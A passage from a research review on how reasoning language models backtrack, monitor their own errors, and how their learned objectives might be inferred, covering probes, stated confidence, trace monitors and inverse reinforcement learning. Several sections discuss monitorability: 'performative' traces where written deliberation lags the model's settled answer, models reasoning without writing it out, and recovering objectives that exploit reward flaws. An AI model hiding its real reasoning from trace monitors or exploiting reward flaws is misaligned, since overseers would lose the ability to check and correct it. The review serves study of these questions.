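A fixed confidence threshold also can't explain why some traces end with the model saying it has already spent a lot of time and will go with its current answer, without any sign of high confidence. A rule that fits the evidence better would make stopping more likely as confidence rises and as the trace gets longer. Researchers could test this by predicting each stop from the internal confidence measure and the number of tokens so far, then checking whether both are needed. Steering alone can't settle the question, because it shows the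 effect of changing the confidence signal but not how much that signal varies in ordinary traces.

### How hard complete accounts have proved

None of these studies fully explains how a language model decides to backtrack. Even much smaller networks are hard to explain fully. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that, among a set of tiny networks, the largest that the Alignment Research Center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next one its researchers worked hard on has 432, and they did not manage to understand it completely. By that standard, the account of the Sokoban network is only partial.

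Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks' mechanisms in full. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes its shift over the past year towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says the team shifted because it needs to investigate misbehaviour in current models and because reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

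*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread early evidence that seemed to show otherwise. If so, finding the parts of a backtracking circuit may become much easier. Researchers would still have to work out how those parts interact over thousands of tokens, as each new sentence changes the input to all of them.

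## Probes and self-reports: when models can tell that they are wrong

Changing a model's internal confidence changes how often it backtracks, but this helps only if the confidence drops when the model has made a mistake. Suppose a model working with the numbers 3, 11, 11 and 12 writes 11 + 11 = 21. If its activations now differ from those after a correct sum, they carry information about the error. The model may also report the error by stating low confidence when asked how sure it is, act on it by returning to the sum unprompted, or repair it by writing 22. A model can have some of these four abilities without the others. For example, it might return to the sum but write 21 again, or state 99% confidence while a probe on its activations detects the mistake.

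The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) takes from psychology the distinction between monitoring one's own thinking and controlling it. A model is monitoring when it carries or reports information about an error, and exercising control when it acts on the error or repairs it.

### Ranking and calibration

AUROC, the usual measure for probes, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

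Calibration is how closely the scores match the actual success rates. If ten answers score 0.9 and seven of them are right, the gap is 0.2. If ten others score 0.6 and six are right, the gap is 0. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers at each score. In this example it is 0.1.

A confidence score can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. A model that gives 95% confidence for every answer and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help find the errors.

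### Probes at intermediate answers

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's activations indicate if an answer it has just proposed is right. They took traces from QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and cut them at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" so that each piece contained one intermediate answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted these answers and compared them with the known correct answers. They then trained a probe to predict whether each answer was right from the last layer's activations at the end of the piece.

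Probes usually had an AUROC above 0.7 on the kind of problem they were trained on, and the probe for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model exceeded 0.9 on AIME. The calibration error was mostly 0.1 or less, with a maximum of 0.14. Many of the best probes were linear.

The probes' ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones transferred to new problems better than their calibration did. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76 on AIME, close to the 0.80 of a probe trained on older AIME problems. But its calibration error was 0.28 instead of 0.10, so a fixed confidence threshold would correspond to a different accuracy on harder problems.

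Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the Llama model on MATH at the first answer that scored above a threshold. Without early stopping, the model's accuracy was 88.6%. With a threshold of 0.85, it used 24% fewer tokens and its accuracy was 88.2%, or about two fewer problems solved. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens.

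Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode correctness but do not fully use it. The savings show that the activations contained enough information for a better stopping rule. But the probe was trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the Llama model was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, including the re-checks, and was never rewarded for stopping early.

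### Hard problems or failing attempts

A probe can get a high AUROC by recognising hard problems, even if it detects nothing about the attempt in progress. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of two problems, and gets nine right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. A probe that gives every easy attempt 0.9 and every hard attempt 0.1 has an AUROC of 0.90 overall, but only 0.5 within each problem.

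*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) uses published DeepSeek-R1 outputs to show that problem difficulty alone can predict whether an attempt will succeed. Scoring each attempt by how often the other attempts at the same problem succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.873, without using the trace. The paper also evaluated a probe within each of 22 problems, using 256 attempts per problem, and found that most of the probe's signal had come from differences between problems. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe on the first step of a small Qwen model's solution had an AUROC of 0.787, almost as high as the 0.800 for the full trace. The paper interprets this as the model knowing from the start that its reasoning will fail, but the probe may only be detecting that the problem looks hard.

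The objection is weaker for Zhang and colleagues' probes, because those use activations from a finished answer. But Zhang and colleagues did not report a comparison of right and wrong answers to the same problem. Saving tokens by stopping early doesn't show that a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones either. The first answer to an easy problem is usually right, so a probe that recognised only easy problems would also save tokens by stopping there.

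Inserting errors deliberately avoids the problem of difficulty. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a linear probe detected errors inserted into the context of five models with an AUROC above 0.98, though such errors may stand out more than the ones a model makes itself. The probe could not predict whether an error would reach the final answer, so the models had information about the errors but didn't reliably act on it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models corrected an inserted error as they continued writing in only 27% of cases.

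### When the trace continues after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early one can tell which answer a model will give. This differs from asking whether the answer is right. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly test recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions. At each point in a trace, they predicted the final answer in three ways:

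- A probe combined the activations from all the tokens so far. Probes on a single token did little better than chance.
- The model had to answer immediately.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash read the trace so far and named the answer that the text had settled on, or "N/A" if there was none.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, while the text reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured this pattern by subtracting the rate at which each of the other two methods' accuracy rose from the rate at which the text reader's did. For example, if the probe went from 80% to 95% over the whole trace and the reader from 20% to 95%, the difference would be 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60.

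| Difference in slope from the text reader | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

They call reasoning with a large difference "performative", because the model writes as though it were still deciding. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the meaning of "New World Order" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in the same answer stayed above 90% throughout. The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1 but less so for GPT-OSS-120B.

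Some of the text after an early commitment is still useful, though. On a question about Python 3, the probe reached about 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for Python 2. DeepSeek-R1 kept writing, identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, so stopping it at 90% would have left the answer wrong.

Boppana and colleagues argue that backtracking and sudden realisations usually reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had 0.020 backtracks, realisations or reconsiderations per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. This difference supports a link with uncertainty, but the abstract's claim that these events appear "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief is too strong. The timing was inconsistent. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow shifts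 in the probe on MMLU but not on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts.

Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold halved token use and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

### Stated confidence at the moment of an error

None of this shows that a model will report its own mistakes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) tested four instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4) on mathematics problems. After every step of a solution, the model wrote one percentage for its confidence in that step and another for its confidence that everything so far was correct. Theron kept problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, and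 used Claude Opus 5.5 to find the first wrong step in each trace. In a test on 100 solutions with known errors, Claude picked the exact step 85 times.

This gave 2,017 traces with a located error. At the first wrong step, the models' average confidence that everything so far was correct ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors, and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Llama's confidence also dropped that much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps.

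Later steps are more likely to come after an error, so Theron compared steps at the same position in the solution. The AUROC of the models' stated confidence then ranged from 0.500 for Phi-4 to 0.561 for Llama. Without that correction, the step number alone had an AUROC of about 0.7, higher than any model's stated confidence.

Theron then cut traces just after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. Making the same edit on correct steps showed how much harm a false alarm does.

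| Correct final answers, % | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a wrong step, marked 95% | 21.2 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| After a wrong step, marked 10% | 27.5 | 20.8 | 8.4 | 24.5 |
| After a correct step, marked 95% | 92.6 | 81.8 | 69.7 | 93.8 |
| After a correct step, marked 10% | 89.1 | 68.8 | 62.1 | 75.7 |

The low number raised correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points. Phi-4's gain is the least certain because it comes from only 25 problems. On correct steps, the low number lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 18.1 points. The loss reached 22.8 points for Llama when the prompt also told the model to re-examine its work whenever its confidence fell below 50%. With that instruction, Llama wrote words of reconsideration in 92% of continuations after a wrong step and the same share after a correct one, so it responded to the number, apparently without checking whether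 the doubt was justified.

An outside checker that inserts doubt must therefore be right often enough for the gains to outweigh the harm. If $\Delta_{\text{err}}$ is the gain on wrong steps and $\Delta_{\text{ok}}$ the loss on correct ones, the share of warnings that point to real errors has to exceed

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{ok}}}{\Delta_{\text{err}}+\Delta_{\text{ok}}}$$

This is 56% for Llama (13.0/(10.2 + 13.0)), 36% for Qwen, 45% for Phi-4 and 67% for Mistral. False alarms also accumulate. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps has a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm over five correct steps.

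Theron concludes that the main obstacle to self-correction is detecting errors, not repairing them. There is strong evidence that these models don't report their errors, but they are also poor at repairing them. Even when Theron added "Wait, I think Step k contains an error", with the number of the actual wrong step, the models reached the right answer only 13% to 43% of the time. The experiment doesn't show whether the models failed to detect the errors or detected them but failed to express that as a percentage. A probe at the step containing the error could distinguish these explanations, as could asking the model to judge the same solution in a fresh prompt.

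### Does reasoning training help?

None of Theron's four models is a reasoning model trained with RLVR, and Theron cautions that the results may not apply to such models. No published experiment seems to have repeated the test on reasoning models, which would mean locating a model's own first error and measuring its stated confidence there. The closest evidence, which concerns finished answers, is mixed.

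Zhang and colleagues found evidence that training matters, since a probe worked much better on the distilled Llama model than on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had not learned to write long traces. The comparison is confounded because the instruct model wrote one short solution per problem, while the distilled model wrote several candidate answers. The distilled model also learned by imitation, so the result doesn't show what reinforcement learning adds.

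In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of non-reasoning models, and it improved as the trace went on. But non-reasoning models also improved, with no change to their weights, when the prompt included three examples of slow thinking from a distilled model. Writing out the deliberation therefore seems to account for at least part of the benefit.

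Liu and colleagues describe two studies that point the opposite way. In one, long traces raised a model's accuracy but made its self-assessment worse. In the other, reasoning models predicted their own success no better than ordinary models did. Cheng and colleagues' traces also suggest that the confidence percentages a reasoning model states are a poor measure of what its activations contain, since they correlated only weakly with the decision to stop.

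### Training a model to reject its own steps

Training models to detect errors has had clearer effects. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained a model to judge its own solutions, then gave it partial solutions to which GPT-4.1 had added mistakes. The model recovered more often than both the starting model and a model trained only to produce solutions. The choice of errors matters, however. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), training on artificial errors did not teach models to correct their own, even when the artificial errors covered the mistakes a model might plausibly make.

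In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used steps that the model had written itself. They scored each partial solution with a value function they call recoverability, which is the unchanged model's chance of success from that point. They estimated it by generating many continuations.

Recoverability often falls without any single step clearly causing the drop. In one Qwen3-14B trace, it fell from 0.891 to 0.188, but no drop between neighbouring steps could be distinguished from sampling noise. The average change was about −0.05 per step, and detecting a change of that size reliably would take roughly 1,600 continuations before and after the step. Xiong and colleagues therefore marked a step as bad only when recoverability had clearly fallen below a set fraction of its starting value. They left later steps unmarked because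 recoverability at those steps might have been low only because of earlier ones.

The method, self-step rejection, works as follows:

1. The unchanged model writes a step of up to 2,048 tokens.
2. A small set of added weights switches on, and the same network scores the step.
3. If the score is high enough, the step stays. Otherwise the program deletes it, and the model tries again from the same point.
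4. The program allows at most eight attempts at each point and 12 rejections in total.

The added weights were first trained on the marked steps, including pairs of good and bad steps that continued the same partial solution. They were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on five sets of competition problems.

| | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
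|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attempt | 54.5 | 25.1 | 56.7 |
| Random rejection | 54.5 | 20.9 | 60.3 |
| Self-step rejection | 64.6 | 30.5 | 66.8 |
| Most common of eight answers | 62.4 | 30.2 | 70.6 |

Self-step rejection generated 1.21 to 1.40 times as many tokens as one attempt, while eight full answers took 7.3 to 8.1 times as many. It did better than random rejection, which shows that picking the right steps to reject matters. Training on pairs was important too. Without it, Qwen's accuracy was 58.5%, probably because the scorer could rely more on how hard the problem was or how far along the solution was.

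This is good evidence that a language model's own network can learn to recognise bad steps before the answer is complete, but not that a model does so without this training. The added weights detect the bad steps and a program deletes the text, so the procedure is more like an explicit sampler than a model that writes "wait" with its failed attempt still in context.

### Monitors outside the model

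Much of the evidence that an answer is wrong is already in the text of the trace. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models examined one reasoning model's traces on AIME 2026 and flagged an average of 4.86 defects in traces with wrong answers, compared with 0.99 in traces with right ones. Some of that difference is probably because the problems it got wrong were harder.

Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SOMA*, used an outside monitor while the model was still reasoning. About every 256 tokens, a fast decision model called Jev reads the trace and gives the probability $p$ that a certain description fits. For overthinking, the description is that the model has reached an answer and keeps re-verifying it without naming a specific concern. A running total $S$, which starts at zero, collects the evidence:

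$$S\leftarrow\max\left\{0,\ S+\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right\}$$

A probability of 0.8 adds about 1.39, and a probability below 0.5 lowers the total. When $S$ first rises above zero, the program inserts a reminder into the trace and resets $S$. If new evidence then reaches a threshold, the program ends the reasoning and makes the model answer.

When applied to overthinking, the monitor cut the reasoning model's tokens by 36% for Qwen3-8B and 16% for a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and average accuracy rose slightly for both. Those figures exclude the computation needed to run the monitor.

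Qian and colleagues also gave the models questions with missing or contradictory information. Here they used the monitor to find traces where the model had detected the flaw but was still working towards a definite answer. Qwen correctly declined to answer 87.2% of these questions, up from 70.5%, and Llama 59.4%, up from 38.2%. Both models also declined more of the questions that did have an answer, with the rate rising from 2.4% to 8.0% for Qwen and from 2.1% to 4.8% for Llama.

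On a subset of these questions, reminders alone made little difference. Qwen declined to answer 72% of them without reminders and 74% with them, while Llama's rate fell from 36% to 32%. The gain came from forcing the reasoning to end. On one question, Qwen noticed at once, and stated in its trace, that a series had no last term, but without the monitor it wrote 6,148 tokens and answered under an assumption of its own.

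A monitor like this works because it looks for visible behaviour, but judging correctness from outside is harder. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) checks a solution by changing the question and testing whether the procedure in the trace still predicts the model's answer. This check rejected 83.6% of wrong traces, but also 45.5% of correct ones.

### Conditions for self-monitoring

Self-monitoring works best once a model has a complete answer and the question supplies something to check it against. The Countdown model that Lee and colleagues studied could compare its result with the target in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues' probes also improved as the model neared an answer. For the distilled Llama model on MATH, their accuracy at predicting whether the next answer would be right rose from 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning to 69% halfway through and 79% at the end. About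 77% of the answers were right, so these accuracies are hard to interpret alone, but the AUROC also rose.

More thinking is less useful when the model has no evidence to check its answers against. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) asked models how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more overconfident. Reasoning models got 48.7% of these judgments right, while a system that could search for evidence got 89.3%.

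Midway through a derivation, a model has no result to check, and its chance of success may decline too gradually for any step to look wrong. In Theron's experiment, percentages written at that stage had almost no value. Internal signals may be more informative. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), an internal confidence signal predicted which errors a model could correct, while measures based on its visible behaviour did not.

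That paper also explains why self-checking can fail even on a finished answer. If a model picks the answer it rates most plausible and then uses the same plausibility estimate to check it, the answer will always pass. For example, a model that misremembers a formula may use the wrong version in both the solution and the check. Detecting the error requires a second signal that can disagree with the first estimate.

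Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, work out how good a check has to be. Suppose each step is right with probability $\mu$. The check accepts a wrong step with probability $e_+$ and rejects a right one with probability $e_-$, and the model redoes rejected steps until one passes. The chance that the accepted step is right is then

$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-)+(1-\mu)\,e_+}$$

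This exceeds $\mu$ exactly when $e_++e_-<1$. With $\mu=0.9$, a check that misses 70% of errors and rejects 10% of right steps raises the chance that an accepted step is right from 90% to 92%. Over ten steps, the chance of success rises from 35% to 44%. If the checker shares most of the solver's mistakes and misses 95% of errors, the chance per step falls to 89.5%, slightly worse than with no check.

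Yu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 million parameters on multiplication and Sudoku. Reinforcement learning could make these models check their steps more often, but it did not reliably reduce their checking errors.

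## Inferring the learned objective from search behaviour

A trained model's learned objective is the goal its behaviour serves, which can differ from the reward used in training. For example, a model that checks an answer five times may be optimising for correctness above almost everything else, or it may check only because traces with checks happened to earn reward in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to work backwards from behaviour to the reward.

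Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, where a policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. A reward of zero for everything is always among them, because it makes all policies equally good.

### One behaviour, many pairs of goal and planner

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best. Other ambiguities disappear if researchers can watch an optimal agent in enough different environments. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse kind, which arises when the agent may not be optimal.

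They split an agent into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. An observer sees only the policy. For any reward at all, some planner produces the observed policy, if only the one that ignores the reward and always behaves that way. A model that re-checks its answers could therefore be any of these:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the best expected result | Correct answers count for a lot and tokens cost little |
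| Follows a fixed routine whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the model in fact does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the model in fact does, 0 for anything else |

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't identify the sensible one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair. The pairs in the last three rows take little more to describe than the behaviour does, so they are among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the reward also gives the opposite goal at nearly the same length. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible pair is shortest. To pick out the sensible pair, researchers have to assume something about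 the planner or the reward that they can't learn from observation alone.

Researchers know more about a language model than about the people Armstrong and Mindermann were writing about, because they can look up the model's training reward, rerun it from any point and alter its activations. But they still have to separate its goal from its planner. For example, the shallow move choice in four-in-a-row could come from a model that aims to win but evaluates only one move ahead, or from one that looks further but aims only for good-looking positions.

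### Rewards that choices cannot tell apart

A common assumption about the planner is that it makes softmax choices, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. If $R(a)$ is the total reward the agent expects after action $a$, and $T$ is a temperature that sets how random its choices are, then

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{R(a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{R(b)/T}}$$

Suppose checking has a reward of 1, stopping has a reward of 0 and the temperature is 1. The agent checks 73% of the time, and it still does if the reward for checking and the temperature both double. Only the ratio of reward to temperature affects behaviour, so a strong preference with very random choices looks the same as a weak preference with more consistent ones. The same is true of the KL-regularised optimum, where the reward appears only as $r/\beta$.

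Knowing the temperature would not settle the matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prove that two kinds of change to the reward still leave a softmax agent's behaviour unaltered. One moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, which makes no practical difference for text because writing a token has only one outcome. The other, potential shaping, matters a good deal. It gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds the difference to the reward for each move. Without discounting of later rewards, this is

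$$R'(s,s')=R(s,s')+\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The added terms cancel over a whole trace, except for those at the two ends. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a trace's chance of success goes from 0.3 to 0.1 to 0.8 before it ends correctly. If $\Phi$ is the chance of success, and zero once the trace is over, the three moves earn −0.2, +0.7 and +0.2, for a total of 0.7. A wrong trace from the same start totals −0.3, so a correct answer still earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one. An agent rewarded for correct answers would therefore write the same traces as one rewarded for each improvement in its chance of success.

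More data of the same kind would not help. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, points out that the reward remains unidentifiable even with perfect information about optimal behaviour.

### The price of a check

Behaviour can still put limits on an objective if one is willing to assume a rational planner. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability 0.05, a check finds the error with probability 0.8, and the model then repairs it half the time. If checks never spoil a right answer, one check gains

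$$0.05\times0.8\times0.5=0.02$$

of a correct answer. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the general principle, in which the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating. A model that chooses rationally and still checks must therefore price a check below 0.02 of a correct answer. If a check takes 200 tokens, it must price a token below 0.0001, so 10,000 tokens have to be worth less than one correct answer.

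Stopping after one check puts a lower bound on the model's penalty for checking. An answer that has passed one check is wrong with probability 0.01/0.96, or about 1%, so a second check of the same quality would gain only about 0.004. If the model is rational, its penalty per check must therefore be between 0.004 and 0.02.

Repeated checks push the price down very quickly, unless each check is weak.

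| Checks already passed | Gain from another check that finds 80% of errors | Gain from another check that finds 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Cheng and colleagues' models stated an answer about eight times per trace. If each repetition came from a check of the stronger kind, the last check would be worth about a millionth of a correct answer. With weak checks, it could be worth a thousand times more. These figures assume that each check has an independent chance of finding the error. A model that repeats the same mistake every time gains even less. The calculation also requires the model's own probability estimates, and models are often badly wrong about their own errors. A check has no net benefit if it turns more than about 2% of right answers into wrong ones.

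None of these limits apply if a model checks from habit, because it would check whether the penalty for checking was zero or half the value of a correct answer. Kang and colleagues found that models re-checked more on easier problem sets, which looks like habit because checking helps less when errors are rare. But steering a model's internal confidence changes how often it backtracks, so the habit is not completely fixed. Behaviour that looks useless can also have a purpose, as when the Sokoban agent's pacing gave it time to plan.

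Longer traces on harder problems can be explained in two ways. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) interprets them as resource rationality, meaning good use of limited computation, which may emerge from training without being rewarded directly. The paper also offers the alternative that models write more because attention is poor at keeping track of intermediate results. The length would then reflect a limitation of the network rather than a judgment about what the extra tokens are worth.

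### How the update rule shapes trace length

Training can also produce behaviour that the reward never favoured. GRPO's learning rule averages over the tokens of each attempt, so each token of attempt $i$, with score $A_i$ and length $|o_i|$, carries a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}$$

In the earlier example with four right attempts out of 16, a wrong attempt scored −0.58. That works out to −0.0012 per token if the attempt has 500 tokens, but only −0.00012 if it has 5,000. Long wrong attempts therefore get a weaker penalty per token than short ones, while short right attempts get a stronger boost per token than long ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this teaches a model to keep right attempts short and make wrong ones longer, and that it may explain part of the growth in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces.

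Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards introduces a bias. The standard deviation is 0.5 when eight of 16 attempts are right and 0.24 when only one is, so the harder question gets about twice the weight.

Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with each version, using a right-or-wrong reward. Under both, traces at first grew longer as the reward rose. Under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after the reward had nearly levelled off, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth and made wrong answers much shorter on the test problems. This is good evidence that the learning rule affects length, although removing two terms at once makes it hard to say how much the division by length contributed.

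Other papers disagree about the size of the effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias and reports that training on right and wrong attempts gave longer outputs than training on right ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects of right and wrong attempts on length largely cancel out in GRPO, and that the bias matters more in a related method, GSPO. Liu and colleagues also found the same division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, even though PPO's published formula doesn't contain it.

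If a model writes 5,000 tokens on problems it fails and 500 on problems it solves, the difference could come entirely from dividing by response length in the training update, even though the reward never depended on length. This could seriously mislead anyone inferring the model's objective, because the model looks as if it values hard problems and invests in them. Liu and colleagues also found "wait" and "aha" in the outputs of DeepSeek-V3-Base, so some self-reflection habits were present before training on the reward.

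### What length penalties change

Developers can put a price on tokens explicitly. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common form, in which a correct answer of $|o|$ tokens earns

$$1-\gamma\,|o|$$

and a wrong answer earns 0. For the 200-token check above, added to a 1,000-token answer, the expected reward falls if $\gamma$ is above about 0.00009. Only correct answers pay the price, so the formula puts no direct charge on a long trace that fails. The paper reports that simply adding such a penalty often lowers accuracy.

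Length penalties can change the search itself. In *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), traces on AIME 2024 became shorter during training, and the share of backtracking among the reasoning behaviours fell from over 30% to just above 10%. Verification and enumeration stayed about as common as before. We would expect this if backtracking had been the least useful way to use tokens. But it doesn't show that the trained model takes the length penalty into account when it decides whether to backtrack, because training could have made backtracking rarer everywhere.

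*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) penalises reflection directly, by an amount that depends on the problem's complexity, and adds a separate length penalty. A model trained this way might rarely check its work, even when the benefit of a check would justify the extra tokens. An observer who assumed that the model plans rationally would then overestimate how heavily it weighs token use.

### Rewards recovered from traces

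Several methods extract rewards from reasoning traces that are useful for training. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected four traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each of 7,000 mathematics and 7,000 programming problems. It then alternated between training a reward model to score Claude's traces above a student model's failed ones and training the student to write traces that scored well and ended in correct answers. With Qwen3-4B as the student, average accuracy was 41.6% on mathematics and 39.8% on programming, compared with 38.4% and 35.5% when only the final answer earned reward.

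In a further test, the student also improved when the learned reward was its only reward. Wu and colleagues go too far in taking this as a sign that the method recovers the latent reward function consistent with the expert. In the main method, the reward model also learned from the student's own successful traces, which it treated as expert traces, so it partly learned correctness rather than anything particular to Claude. Many different rewards would also teach the same behaviour, because of potential shaping, and one that rewards progress may well teach it faster than the expert's actual objective would.

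Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid an outside checker. Their reward model learns to separate good traces from bad. The good ones are the demonstrations and any student trace with the same final answer. The bad ones are student traces with a different answer and demonstrations into which the researchers have inserted errors. They tested the learned reward in three ways:

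- **Training:** it produced better models than imitating the demonstrations in seven of nine combinations of model and task, counting the best of three versions of the reward each time.
- **Choosing among answers:** picking the highest-scoring of 16 traces beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points.
- **Finding errors:** for the Llama model, the sharpest drop in reward fell within one token of an inserted error 65.8% of the time, against about 12% by chance.

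These results show that the learned reward works well as a tool. But it also improved the choice among traces when it came from a different base model or task, which suggests that it measures the general quality of reasoning rather than a particular demonstrator's goals. In some runs the reward kept rising while accuracy did not, so optimizing for it could lead a model away from what the demonstrations were meant to teach.

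Some work comes closer to the inverse problem by examining the trained model itself. *IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructs the implicit objective of models trained on human preferences and searches the recovered reward for features that exploit flaws in the original reward. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) compares checkpoints from throughout training and describes the changes as a weighted list of plain-language objectives. Checkpoints are valuable evidence because they show the direction of change, but drift caused by the update rule could presumably appear on the list as an objective. *Learning from Failures* (2025) uses cases that earlier reward models got wrong to sharpen the reconstruction. It notes that the long-standing ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning remains when the method is applied to language models.

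Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, deal with the ambiguity by fixing the planner in advance. Their models had to say what someone would tell a friend about, for example, a cake worth between one and five stars, choosing from eight phrases. A formula from research on human politeness gives the probability of each phrase $u$:

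$$P(u)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\,\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)\,]\big)$$

The three utilities represent being informative, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. The weights $\omega$ are shares of a mixture, which fixes their scale, and $\alpha$ is the inverse temperature. Prompting models to be informative raised the fitted weight on information, so the method passes a basic check.

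The fitted values depend on which utilities the formula includes. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that goals from studies of people may not be the ones that best describe language models. Because the formula can only divide a model's behaviour among the utilities it contains, even a fixed verbal habit would appear as some mixture of them. Still, this approach would suit re-checking, with the chance of being right and the number of tokens as the utilities.

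### Changing the price and the payoff

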